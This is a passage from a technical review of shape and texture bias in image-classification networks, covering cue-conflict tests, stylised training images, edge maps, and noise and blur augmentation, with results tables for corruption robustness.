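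Another way of removing the cues reverses the order, with accuracy falling more without texture than without shape. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, reduced texture with a diffusion process that spreads colour along edges but much less across them, leaving little fine detail after more than 16,000 steps. To remove shape, they divided each image into 32 irregular cells and filled each cell with a random piece of the same image. A ResNet-101 correctly classified 98.9% of the intact images, 84.8% of the scrambled ones and only 32.6% of those without texture. The cells are about as large as the patches in a 6 × 6 grid, so their size can't explain why this network coped so much better with scrambling than the earlier one, although its greater depth or different training might. Across 43 networks, a shape score calculated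 from these accuracies correlated strongly with the cue-conflict score. Removal tests therefore don't always contradict the cue-conflict test, and their results depend heavily on how they remove a cue.

The features a network relies on also vary with the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five sets of satellite and aerial images and five sets of medical images, and compared them with networks for ordinary photographs. The remote-sensing networks lost the most accuracy when the filter reduced texture, which makes sense for classes such as farmland that have no characteristic outline. Most of the medical networks depended strongly on colour, as might be expected for images of skin or stained tissue. Discouraging networks from using texture would therefore remove useful information in remote sensing, even if it helps with ordinary photographs.

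Burgert and colleagues note that shape, texture and colour overlap, so each of their filters reduces a cue without eliminating it and may affect the other cues. The human results come from brief glimpses of images in 16 categories, which may not represent everyday vision.

### How both results can be right

A network's preference is the cue it follows when two cues point to different answers, and its reliance on a cue is the accuracy it loses when that cue is missing.

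The two-feature model shows that a classifier can have an almost total preference for a feature but hardly rely on it. Without added noise, the classifier almost always follows the small, clean feature B, even when B indicates the wrong label. If we set B to zero, the classifier uses the large, noisy feature A and is still 97.7% accurate, because A carries enough information to take B's place.

With a third cue, the same network can prefer texture and still rely more on local shape. Suppose it needs at least 3 units of evidence to recognise an object, and a photograph of a cat supplies 1 unit from the overall outline, 3 from local contours and 2 from the fur. Smoothing away the fur leaves 4 units, so the network still recognises the cat. Shuffling small patches destroys the outline and the local contours, leaving only 2 units, so the network no longer recognises the cat.

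In the cue-conflict image, the cat's outline still supplies 1 unit of evidence for "cat". The elephant skin that replaces the fur supplies 2 units for "elephant", and its folds, which overwrite many of the cat's local contours, add another 2. The network answers "elephant", which counts as a choice of texture. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern of the ResNet-50 results without assuming an error in either measurement. The first objection of Burgert and colleagues matters here because half of the evidence for "elephant" comes from local contours, yet the test attributes the whole answer to texture.

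### The replies of 2026

Kim and colleagues, in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that the cue-conflict images are flawed but propose a different remedy. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in these images, and the participants identified 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. People may therefore pick the shape because they can't recognise the texture, so the 95.9% partly reflects how the images were made.

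They also criticise the ratio. A network that names 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that names 80% and 20%. The ratio can also rise while the network gets worse at recognising shapes. Kim and colleagues observed this when they reduced the numerical precision at which ResNets were stored from 32 bits to 2. The cue-conflict score moved towards shape, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell and their own test showed that the networks became less sensitive to both cues.

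That test uses 6,000 source photographs from 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. For the shape images, Kim and colleagues blurred the inside of the object and drew its remaining contours in white on black. For the texture images, they cut patches from the inside of the object and rearranged them. The score for each image is 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer among all the network's classes, so a correct answer ranked second scores 1/2. A standard ResNet-50 averages 0.56 on the shape images and 0.57 on the texture images.

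This near-tie doesn't show which cue the network would follow when shape and texture conflict, because every image contains only one of them. The result also depends on the choice of categories. Among categories without a distinctive shape or texture, the expected effects of shape-focused training were no longer statistically significant. Kim and colleagues validated the test partly by checking that such training raised the preference for shape, as they had assumed it would, so the test can't provide independent evidence for that assumption.

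Kayyam (2026), in the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that CNNs are biased towards texture and attributes this to their architecture. Kayyam trained small networks from scratch, without augmentation, on artificial 28 × 28 pixel images in which squares always had stripes and circles always had dots, so either cue was enough to learn the task. The networks were then tested with conflicting cues and with one cue removed. When the cues conflicted, the networks followed texture, and their accuracy at classifying by shape collapsed. The removal test agreed, as the networks did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The abstract, published as *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that apparent evidence of shape bias usually reflects reliance on local fragments of an object rather than its global structure. On this view, the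 local shape that Burgert and colleagues found is not what people mean by recognising an object by its shape.

Kayyam attributes the CNN's reliance on texture to convolution, which processes small areas, and to pooling, which summarises neighbouring responses and so discards the positions that define a global shape. The experiment gives this explanation only limited support, because texture alone also beat shape alone in a plain network with no convolution or other built-in spatial structure. The objects also varied in size and position, which may have made the texture easier to learn. A version of the CNN with sparser activity relied more on shape, consistent with the architectural explanation, but the improvement did not carry over to textured versions of two standard datasets of small images.

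### How training changes the preference

The experiments of Hermann and colleagues suggest that a network's reliance on shape or texture depends more on its training data than on its architecture. Replacing convolution with local attention, which weighs nearby positions by their content, barely changed the shape bias of an ImageNet network (20.2%, compared with 23.2%). They also trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters composed of small letters, such as an H made of many small Ts. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. This shows only that CNNs can learn global shape when the labels require it, whereas either cue was sufficient for Kayyam's networks. But Hermann and colleagues also changed which cue a network relies on when both are available, without changing its architecture.

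How training images are cropped affects how much a network relies on shape. Standard ImageNet training uses random crops that may cover as little as 8% of the picture. Such a crop often cuts off a cat's outline but still contains fur. Training on centre crops instead raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%. Blur raised the shape bias to 25.2%, colour distortion to 25.8% and noise to 30.7%, when each was applied on its own to half of the training images.

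The effects add up. Each row below adds one change to those above it, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | Shape matches | Texture matches | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 15.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 17.2 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
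| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + more frequent augmentation | 33.3 | 27.1 | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + three times longer training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

In this series, shape bias rises because shape matches increase and texture matches decrease, so the rise isn't just an artefact of the ratio. But shape bias and robustness are only loosely related. Colour distortion alone provides 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches, while the last three changes raise shape bias by 26 points and sketch accuracy by less than one. The sketches are black and white, so the early gain may come from relying less on colour rather than less on texture.

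Hermann and colleagues also tested whether networks that prefer texture still represent shape. They froze the networks and trained linear classifiers to identify the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images from the hidden layers. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the classifiers identified 77.9% of the shapes and 65.6% of the textures, where guessing would give about 6%. In ResNet-50, they identified 66.2% of the shapes and 80.9% of the textures, and shape accuracy fell in the layers closer to the output. These networks therefore compute a good deal of shape information that has little influence on their answers, so reweighting the features they already have could be enough to raise the shape bias.

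### What "suppresses texture" can mean

The claim that a training method suppresses texture may mean that the network follows texture less often when shape and texture conflict, that it loses less accuracy when texture is missing, or that its hidden layers no longer encode texture. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a ResNet-50 with standard training strongly favors texture in the cue-conflict test but keeps 80% of its accuracy after the bilateral filter, and AlexNet's hidden layers encode plenty of information about shape that is not reflected in its answers.

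Whether reliance on a cue or preference between cues matters more depends on the shift. Fog, blur and noise mostly weaken texture without making it point to another class, so reliance is the better guide to how a network will cope with them. A misleading cue, such as water behind a landbird, does point to another class, so preference is more relevant. Raising a network's shape bias could therefore leave it just as vulnerable to fog if it still needs texture to recognise ordinary photographs.

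## Training on stylised images

Stylisation targets texture more directly than the other interventions because it aims to make texture useless for predicting the label. In the two-feature model, replacing feature B with a random draw eliminated B's weight. Geirhos and colleagues tried to randomise texture in the same way throughout ImageNet, and they credited the resulting robustness to the network's stronger shape bias. In a later study, raising shape bias without stylisation did not produce this robustness.

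### Making Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues made their set of stylised photographs, Stylized-ImageNet, with adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which works in four steps:

1. A trained network, the encoder, turns the photograph and a randomly chosen painting into feature maps. Each map records how strongly one kind of pattern appears at each position.
2. For each map, the algorithm calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over all positions, separately for the photograph c and the painting s.
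3. It changes each value in the photograph's map to σ(s) · (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s), so that the map takes on the painting's mean and standard deviation.
4. A second network, the decoder, turns the changed maps back into an image.

Suppose one feature map responds to fine stripes. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1 in a photograph of a tabby cat, while in the painting they are 0.5 and 0.2. AdaIN changes a response of 4 on the cat's flank to 0.5 + 0.2 × (4 − 2)/1 = 0.9. Stripes become fainter everywhere, but the flank is still the stripiest part of the image. Because AdaIN keeps this relative ordering, it preserves the layout, but it may also leave traces of the original texture.

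The cue-conflict test uses images made with a different, slower style-transfer method than the one used for Stylized-ImageNet. If a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet does well on the test, that can't be due only to training on the same kind of stylisation.

Geirhos and colleagues checked whether local texture still predicted the label by using networks that combine evidence from many small patches but can't use the patches' arrangement. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the correct label is among the network's five most probable answers.

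| Network | Photographs (%) | Stylised images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| Limited to 33 × 33 pixel patches | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| Limited to 17 × 17 pixel patches | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| Limited to 9 × 9 pixel patches | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Each network was trained and tested on the same kind of image. Stylisation makes the task harder for all of them, but the standard network keeps 85% of its accuracy, while the network limited to the smallest patches keeps only 14%. This is good evidence that very local patterns lose most of their usefulness for classification when images are stylised. However, a network limited to patches of 33 × 33 pixels still reaches 48.9% accuracy, and patches of that size can contain pieces of an object's contour. A network could therefore do fairly well on Stylized-ImageNet by recognising local shapes, without using the whole outline.

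### What the training changed

Training on the stylised images raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 22% to 81%, so the intervention clearly changed which cue the network prefers. Its effect on robustness depends on the training recipe:

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.13 | 76.7 |
| Stylised images | 60.18 | 77.3 |
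| Both | 74.59 | 69.3 |
| Both, then photographs alone | 76.72 | 73.8 |

The network trained on stylised images alone has a shape bias of 81%, but it makes slightly more errors on ImageNet-C than the standard network. Corruption reduces its accuracy by less because its accuracy on undamaged photographs is already 16 points lower than the standard network's. Training on both stylised images and photographs gives the best result on ImageNet-C, reducing the error for 13 of the 15corruptions. Adding a final stage of training on photographs produces the only network that beats the standard one on ordinary photographs, but more than half of the gain on ImageNet-C is lost, as the error rises from 69.3 to 73.8.

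Geirhos and colleagues also tested the network trained on stylised images alone with another set of distortions, including uniform noise, reduced contrast and high-pass filtering, which keeps only fine detail. Although it had not trained on these distortions, it was more accurate than the standard network on all but low-pass filtering, which blurs the image. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings add a lot of fine detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges. Blur is also a weakness on ImageNet-C, where switching from standard training to stylised images alone lowers the error for Gaussian noise from 79.8 to 71.2 but raises it for defocus blur from 74.7 to 88.8. A preference for shape therefore doesn't protect against every kind of damage to fine detail.

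These experiments show that stylisation can increase both shape bias and robustness. But stylisation also makes the training images much more varied, and that variety could be what improves robustness.

### Raising shape bias without stylisation

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, separated the two effects by training networks on edge maps, which are white outlines on a black background. An edge map keeps an object's shape and removes its texture without adding varied styles. They also stylised the edge maps with paintings, which adds varied textures but does not restore the original ones. Finally, they blended the stylised edge maps equally with the photographs, which brings back the original texture.

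They trained 18-layer ResNets on 20 ImageNet classes. The comparison network trained only on ordinary photographs. Each of the others trained first on one of these sets and then on a mixture of that set and photographs. They measured preference for shape or texture on 100 cue-conflict images whose shape and texture both belonged to the 20 classes. Mean corruption accuracy is the average accuracy over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, so higher is better. The shape bias in the table is calculated from the two columns before it.

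| Training data | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Mean corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.69 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.64 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.01 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.81 |
| Stylised edge maps overlaid on photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 78.96 |

Training on edge maps quadruples the number of shape answers but slightly reduces robustness. Overlaying the stylised edge maps on photographs cuts shape answers from 55 to 22 and raises accuracy on corrupted images by 7 points. If shape bias caused the robustness, accuracy should have risen in the first case and fallen in the second.

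The texture answers don't support the idea that using texture less improves robustness, whatever the network uses instead, either. The edge-map network gives 15 texture answers and the overlay network 13, yet their accuracies on corrupted images are 17 points apart. All the networks classify about 87% of undamaged photographs correctly, so a difference in ordinary accuracy can't explain the gap.

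Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the varied styles cause the robustness and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. They argue that training works best when the images vary greatly in appearance but stay close to natural ones. Consistent with this, stylising the edge maps adds variety and raises corruption accuracy by 10 points, and overlaying the stylised edges on photographs makes the images more natural and raises accuracy further. Accuracy fell when the overlay contained too little of the photograph or too little of the stylised edges. Styles taken from other training photographs worked nearly as well as paintings, so the benefit doesn't depend on anything specific to art.

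### How much this comparison proves

The ranking by shape bias depends on how it is measured. Mummadi and colleagues count shape answers, and by that measure training on edge maps produces more shape bias than training on stylised photographs, 46 against 34. By the ratio that Geirhos and colleagues introduced, stylised photographs come first with 94%, because the network trained on them almost never answers with the texture. A second test supports the ranking by count. On photographs shuffled in a 4 × 4 grid, the edge-map network was 28% accurate and the stylised-photograph network 36%, so the edge-map network depended more on the arrangement of the parts. The case against shape bias doesn't depend on which ranking is right, because even by the ratio, edge maps raise shape bias from 22% to 75% without improving robustness.

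The main experiment is small, but the pattern holds in larger ones. With 200 classes, training first on edge maps and then on stylised and natural photographs gave more shape answers than training on the photographs alone (337 against 273, out of 880), but a lower corruption accuracy (47.7% against 52.4%). Mummadi and colleagues also repeated the 20-class experiment with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. Edge maps never beat natural photographs in these runs. The overlay, which had a small lead in the main experiment, came 0.1 to 2.2 points behind stylised photographs, but it still had a lower shape bias and was far more robust than standard training. These results support the finding that a modest shape bias can go with high robustness, but not that the overlay is the best training set.

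The edge maps are a weaker part of the design, because they look nothing like photographs, damaged or not. A network might learn one way of classifying outlines and another for photographs, and only the second would matter on ImageNet-C. Mummadi and colleagues also had to weight the loss on edge maps at about a hundredth of the loss on photographs in the second stage of training, because a larger weight lowered accuracy on photographs. The shuffling test shows that the network's dependence on shape carries over to photographs, which reduces these concerns but doesn't remove them.

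Another control overlays plain edge maps on photographs, which keeps the images natural but adds hardly any variety. DenseNet-121's corruption accuracy was 65.0% with plain edges, compared with 62.7% for photographs alone and 79.0% with stylised edges. For MobileNetV2, the figures were 60.3%, 56.5% and 70.0%. Natural-looking images are therefore not enough, and most of the gain comes from the varied styles. But the plain overlay barely changed the shape bias, so this control doesn't test whether a strong shape bias would help if the images also looked natural. None of these training sets combines a strong shape bias with natural-looking images and little variety, which would be the fairest test of the popular account.

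The study also doesn't test reliance on texture, since neither cue-conflict images nor shuffling measures how much accuracy a network loses when texture alone is missing. Stylised photographs might reduce this reliance in a way that edge maps do not. Mummadi and colleagues showed that a higher shape bias isn't sufficient for robustness, but they didn't rule out that stylisation works partly by making texture less necessary. They also found that adjusting only a network's normalisation layers raised both shape bias and accuracy on corrupted images, which suggests reweighting as another possible cause.

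### Other ways of adding variety

If variety is the cause, other varied changes to the training images should give similar gains that partly overlap with those from stylisation. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) compared stylisation with TrivialAugment, which randomly changes the geometry or colour of each image. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table shows accuracy on corrupted versions of both.

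| Training | CIFAR-100, corrupted (%) | TinyImageNet, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48.8 | 24.6 |
| Stylisation | 62.3 | 34.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 65.9 | 39.4 |
| Both | 70.1 | 44.4 |

TrivialAugment does better than stylisation, although it was not designed to suppress texture. On CIFAR-100, stylisation alone gains 13.4 points and TrivialAugment alone gains 17.0, but combining them gains only 21.3, well below the sum of 30.4. This shortfall would be expected if the two methods worked partly through the same cause, but gains also tend to shrink as accuracy rises.

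The result is also compatible with the popular account. TrivialAugment changes colours, and colour distortion raised shape bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, so TrivialAugment may weaken texture too. Some of the gain may instead come from changes that resemble the test corruptions. Siedel and colleagues included a second set of corruptions, chosen to be more diverse and less similar to the usual ones, and TrivialAugment raised accuracy on it from 46.7% to 58.6%. This gain is smaller than the one on the usual set but still large, so resemblance probably explains only part of the improvement.

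*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness* (2025) tested stylisation on segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, for example as road or car. The study divided each training image into irregular cells and gave each cell its own style. A convolutional network trained on images with a single style was about as robust to corruptions as one trained on the originals, but robustness rose with the number of cells, up to 16. The benefit therefore depended on variety within the image, though differently styled cells may also disrupt texture more thoroughly, because neighbouring parts of the same object no longer share a pattern.

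### When the shift is itself one of style

Suppressing texture should help more with drawings than with corruptions, because drawings lack the original texture. The usual test is PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches that *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) introduced. A network is trained on three of these image types and tested on the fourth.

Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020), in *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, replaced 10% of the training images with stylised versions. They measured accuracy on sketches, shape bias and, as Hermann and colleagues had done, how well linear classifiers could predict shape and texture from one of the last layers. All figures are percentages.

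| Training | Accuracy on sketches | Shape bias | Shape readable from layer | Texture readable from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 65.7 | 5.2 | 47.0 | 100.0 |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 71.9 | 8.6 | 52.7 | 99.4 |
| The same with stylisation | 78.9 | 29.1 | 59.1 | 99.1 |

Accuracy on sketches rises together with shape bias, as the popular account predicts, but nearly half of the gain in accuracy comes from flips, crops and colour changes, which barely change shape bias. After training on stylised images, the network also still encodes texture almost perfectly, though Somavarapu and colleagues suggest that its final layer may learn not to use it.

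Suppressing texture does not fully explain the benefit of stylised images, since accuracy was lower when every training image was stylised than when only some were. Accuracy on sketches was 80.4% with half of the images stylised and 75.4% with all of them. Accuracy on cartoons fell further, from 78.8% with 10% stylised to 72.1% with all. The benefit seems to depend on mixing stylised and ordinary images, which agrees with the results on ImageNet-C.

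The choice of styles also matters. Somavarapu and colleagues measured 79.6% accuracy on sketches with styles taken from cartoons and 74.0% with styles taken from photographs. Cartoons, with their dark outlines and flat areas, resemble sketches more than photographs do, so some of the gain may come from training on similar images. However, styles from a large collection of paintings gave 78.9%, so resemblance is not essential.

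The gains are concentrated where style changes most. On PACS as a whole, stylisation with paintings reached 84.6%, compared with 81.8% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On a benchmark of photographs from four different collections, it roughly matched the best earlier method (73.8% against 73.9%). *Feature Stylization and Domain-aware Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2021), which changes the style of a network's internal features instead of its images, reports a similar pattern, with clear gains on art and sketches and a slight loss on photographs. ImageNet-R also involves a change of style, but stylisation had almost no advantage over AugMix there.

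#### From a computer game to real streets

Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, tested which properties of the styles matter. They trained segmentation networks on scenes from a computer game and tested them on three sets of real street photographs. They measured accuracy by dividing the area that both the network and the correct labels assign to a class by the area that either assigns to it, then averaging over 19 classes.

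Stylising each image once, with a style drawn from 10,000 paintings, worked better than making three stylised versions of each image from a set of only 15 styles. The complexity of the paintings' texture made almost no difference, with scores of 32.1, 32.2 and 32.2 for low, medium and high complexity.

The effect of the larger pool favours the explanation by variety, although a larger pool may also suppress texture better. Fifteen styles assigned at random are already unrelated to the labels, so if stylisation replaced texture as completely as the random draw replaced feature B, adding styles would not suppress texture any further. But the replacement is incomplete, and with only 15 styles a network might learn what asphalt looks like in each and so continue to use its texture. This would be much harder with 10,000 styles.

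Resemblance between the training and test images explains little in this case. Eisenhardt and colleagues also took styles from the real street photographs used for testing, which should have made the training images more like the test images, but styles from paintings worked better.

Random changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue did about as well as stylisation with 15 styles. The table compares these colour changes with the full recipe, which combines them with many styles, several versions of each image and some unstylised images.

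| Training | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Game images only | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| With colour changes | 37.9 | 36.5 |
| Full recipe | 40.7 | 40.0 |

Colour changes alone provide about 70% of the gain for the ResNet-50, but only about a quarter for the transformer, which combines information from distant parts of an image from the start. Eisenhardt and colleagues link this difference to evidence that transformers have less texture bias and so benefit less from colour changes. But if stylisation worked only by suppressing texture, it should also have helped the transformer much less, and the transformer still gained almost five points from the full recipe.

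Eisenhardt and colleagues warn that stylisation can make classes that differ only in texture harder to tell apart, and can damage small objects. In another experiment with a ResNet-50, the full recipe raised the score for road from 44.6 to 80.2 but slightly lowered the score for trains, which was already very low.

#### Pathology slides from other hospitals

Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so a network trained on slides from some hospitals may fail on slides from another. The usual remedy, stain augmentation, varies the colours of the stain within a realistic range. In *Learning domain-agnostic visual representation for computational pathology using medically-irrelevant style transfer augmentation*, Yamashita, Long and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect breast cancer in lymph-node tissue from four hospitals and tested them on tissue from a fifth.

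| Training images | Accuracy at the fifth hospital (%) |
|---|---|
| Stylised with paintings | 93.7 |
| Stylised with everyday photographs | 92.3 |
| With stain augmentation | 83.3 |
| Stylised with other pathology slides | 83.1 |

Painting styles beat realistic styles by more than 10 points, even though paintings have nothing to do with pathology. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that the networks may learn to rely on shape because stylisation removes hospital-specific texture, or that paintings may provide a wider range of changes than slides do.

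A second task, predicting a genetic subtype of bowel cancer from slides, provided some evidence for the first explanation. The network trained with paintings performed best when the test images kept only fairly low frequencies, while networks trained with stain augmentation or standardised stain colours needed more fine detail. Stronger stylisation also worked better than weaker, but it makes the images more varied as well as removing more texture, so this comparison doesn't separate the explanations. The breast cancer result comes from only ten slides at a single new hospital and may differ elsewhere.

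Newer medical studies suggest that the benefit depends on what changes between datasets. *Stylizing ViT* (2026) introduces a style-transfer network designed to preserve anatomy and reports the best results so far on the same breast cancer benchmark. The network helped less on photographs of skin conditions, where skin tone, lighting and camera conditions vary together.

*Simple, Safe, and Overlooked* (2026) challenges the texture explanation most directly. Its method transfers only the overall statistics of the red, green and blue channels from one image to another, which leaves anatomy intact and does not replace texture. Across nineteen medical datasets, the method matched or surpassed augmentation with generative style transfer. Much of the gain in medical imaging may therefore come from making networks less sensitive to colour. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the poor result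 of stain augmentation in the breast cancer experiment, unless the realistic stain colours covered too narrow a range. Because stylisation changes colour and texture together, a gain from stylisation is not enough to identify the feature family responsible.

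## Training with noise or blur

In the two-feature model, noise augmentation discourages a classifier from using low-amplitude features. Fine detail in photographs has a much smaller amplitude than broad areas of light and dark, so noise augmentation should make a network depend less on fine detail and cope better when that detail is damaged. Experiments on image classifiers support much of this, but they also show large drops in accuracy on fog and low contrast, and some of the gains may come simply from training on noisy images.

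### Spatial frequency and sensitivity maps

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern of light and dark repeats across an image. In a photo of a tabby cat in front of a wall that gradually darkens from left to right, the wall's shading is low frequency, the cat's stripes are medium frequency and its individual hairs are high frequency. The Fourier transform describes any image as a sum of wave patterns, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. In photographs, the low frequencies are by far the strongest.

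Both ends of this range help a network classify images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on severely filtered images. Accuracy was above 30% when the images looked like blobs of colour, and about 50% when they contained only fine detail that people can hardly see.

To find out which frequencies disturb a trained network, Yin and colleagues made sensitivity maps:

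1. They took a single wave pattern and scaled it to a fixed overall strength.
2. They added it to the test images or subtracted it from them, at random and separately for each colour channel.
3. They recorded the network's error rate.
4. They repeated this for the other wave patterns and plotted the error rates, with the lowest frequencies at the centre of the map.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise augmentation and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. A test with random noise limited to a band of frequencies showed a similar pattern. The standard network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other networks in the lowest band, but far more in high bands.

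The image alterations that fool a standard network contain more high frequencies than photographs do, but those that fool an adversarially trained network are mostly low-frequency. Filtering out high frequencies would not stop attacks on a standard network, however, because wave patterns at almost any frequency can mislead it.

### Gains on noise, losses on fog

The table shows the accuracy that Yin and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions. All figures are percentages.

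| Test images | Standard training | Noise augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 83.6 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |
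| Average of all corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 |

The frequencies that each corruption changes explain much of this pattern. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it contains far more fine detail (high frequencies) than a photograph. Blur mainly removes fine detail. Fog adds a broad haze, which is mostly low frequencies. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards the average brightness, so the change has the same mix of frequencies as the photograph, mostly low ones. Defocus and motion blur are exceptions, because neither method improves accuracy on them.

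Whether noise augmentation helps overall depends on the metric. It raises average accuracy by 5.6 points but lowers mean corruption error only from 100, the value assigned to the standard network, to 98. Mean corruption error gives more weight to corruptions that the standard network handles well, such as fog, where noise augmentation raises the error rate from 10% to 28%. On ImageNet, noise augmentation raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% but lowered it from 57.2% to 47.4% on fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% on low contrast.

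The two-feature model does not predict the drop in accuracy on low-contrast images. Halving the contrast halves every feature, which leaves the sign of a linear score unchanged. A deep network, however, might learn from noisy images to ignore faint variation, and at low contrast the object is faint too. A sensitivity map can't show this, because it is made by adding patterns to images with normal contrast.

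Yin and colleagues found a limit to the frequency explanation when they trained a network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency patterns on the map, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest. Low sensitivity to individual waves therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to a corruption made of similar frequencies. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because photographs carry so much of their information at low frequencies.

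A network can also improve on noise without getting worse on fog. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations from AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image operations, and it still raised accuracy to 78.3% on shot noise, 94.6% on fog and 95.3% on low contrast.

### The right amount of noise

Earlier studies had found that training on noise helped little with other corruptions. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, attributed this partly to the training recipe. They started with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, added Gaussian noise to only half of the images in each batch, and tuned the strength of the noise. The best standard deviation was about 0.5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, which makes an image very grainy. Noise training that started from random weights gave worse results.

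They also trained a small generator network to produce the noise that caused the classifier the most errors, while the classifier learned to classify the noisy images correctly. This differs from ordinary adversarial training because the generator learns a general distribution of noise instead of a change tailored to each image. In the basic version, the generator draws noise independently for each pixel. In another version, the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated, so it can form small clumps.

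The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column leaves out the three noise corruptions.

| Training | ImageNet photographs | All 15 corruptions | 12 without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Noise at the five strengths in ImageNet-C | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| Noise at strength 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Learned noise, independent pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| Stylised images and photographs | 74.6 | 45.2 | 46.6 |
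| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| Learned noise in clumps, with stylisation | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 |

Training with noise at strength 0.5 improves accuracy by 10.2 points across all corruptions, but by only 4.8 points when the noise categories are excluded. Training on the benchmark's own five strengths of Gaussian noise gives higher accuracy on the noise corruptions (about 65%, compared with 58%) but lower accuracy on the others. AugMix does worse than noise training on the full benchmark but better when the noise categories are excluded.

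Accuracy also improved on several corruptions that damage fine detail. Training with noise at strength 0.5 raised accuracy from 39% to 47% on defocus blur and from 27% to 38% on glass blur. Accuracy on fog fell only slightly, from 46% to 44%, and accuracy on low contrast stayed at 39%. The unaltered images in each batch may have prevented the larger losses that Yin and colleagues found, but the comparison isn't exact because Rusak and colleagues used the published ImageNet-C files, which have extra JPEG compression, whereas the earlier test applied the corruptions directly.

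Robustness also depends on how closely the training noise resembles the test images. Training with clumped noise raised accuracy on snowy images to 39%, compared with 36% for learned noise with independent pixels. Rusak and colleagues attribute this to the clumped noise's similarity to snowflakes.

### Noise in one part of the image

Noise augmentation usually lowers accuracy somewhat on undamaged images, possibly because the network stops using fine detail that would have helped it. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this drop in accuracy is necessary by adding noise only to a randomly placed square of each image. The rest of the image stays sharp, so the network can still learn from its detail.

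In the table, lower corruption errors are better. CIFAR-10 errors are relative to the standard network, and ImageNet errors are relative to AlexNet.

| Network | Training | Accuracy, undamaged (%) | Mean corruption error | Without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 96.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | Noise everywhere | 94.1 | 88.7 | 99.5 |
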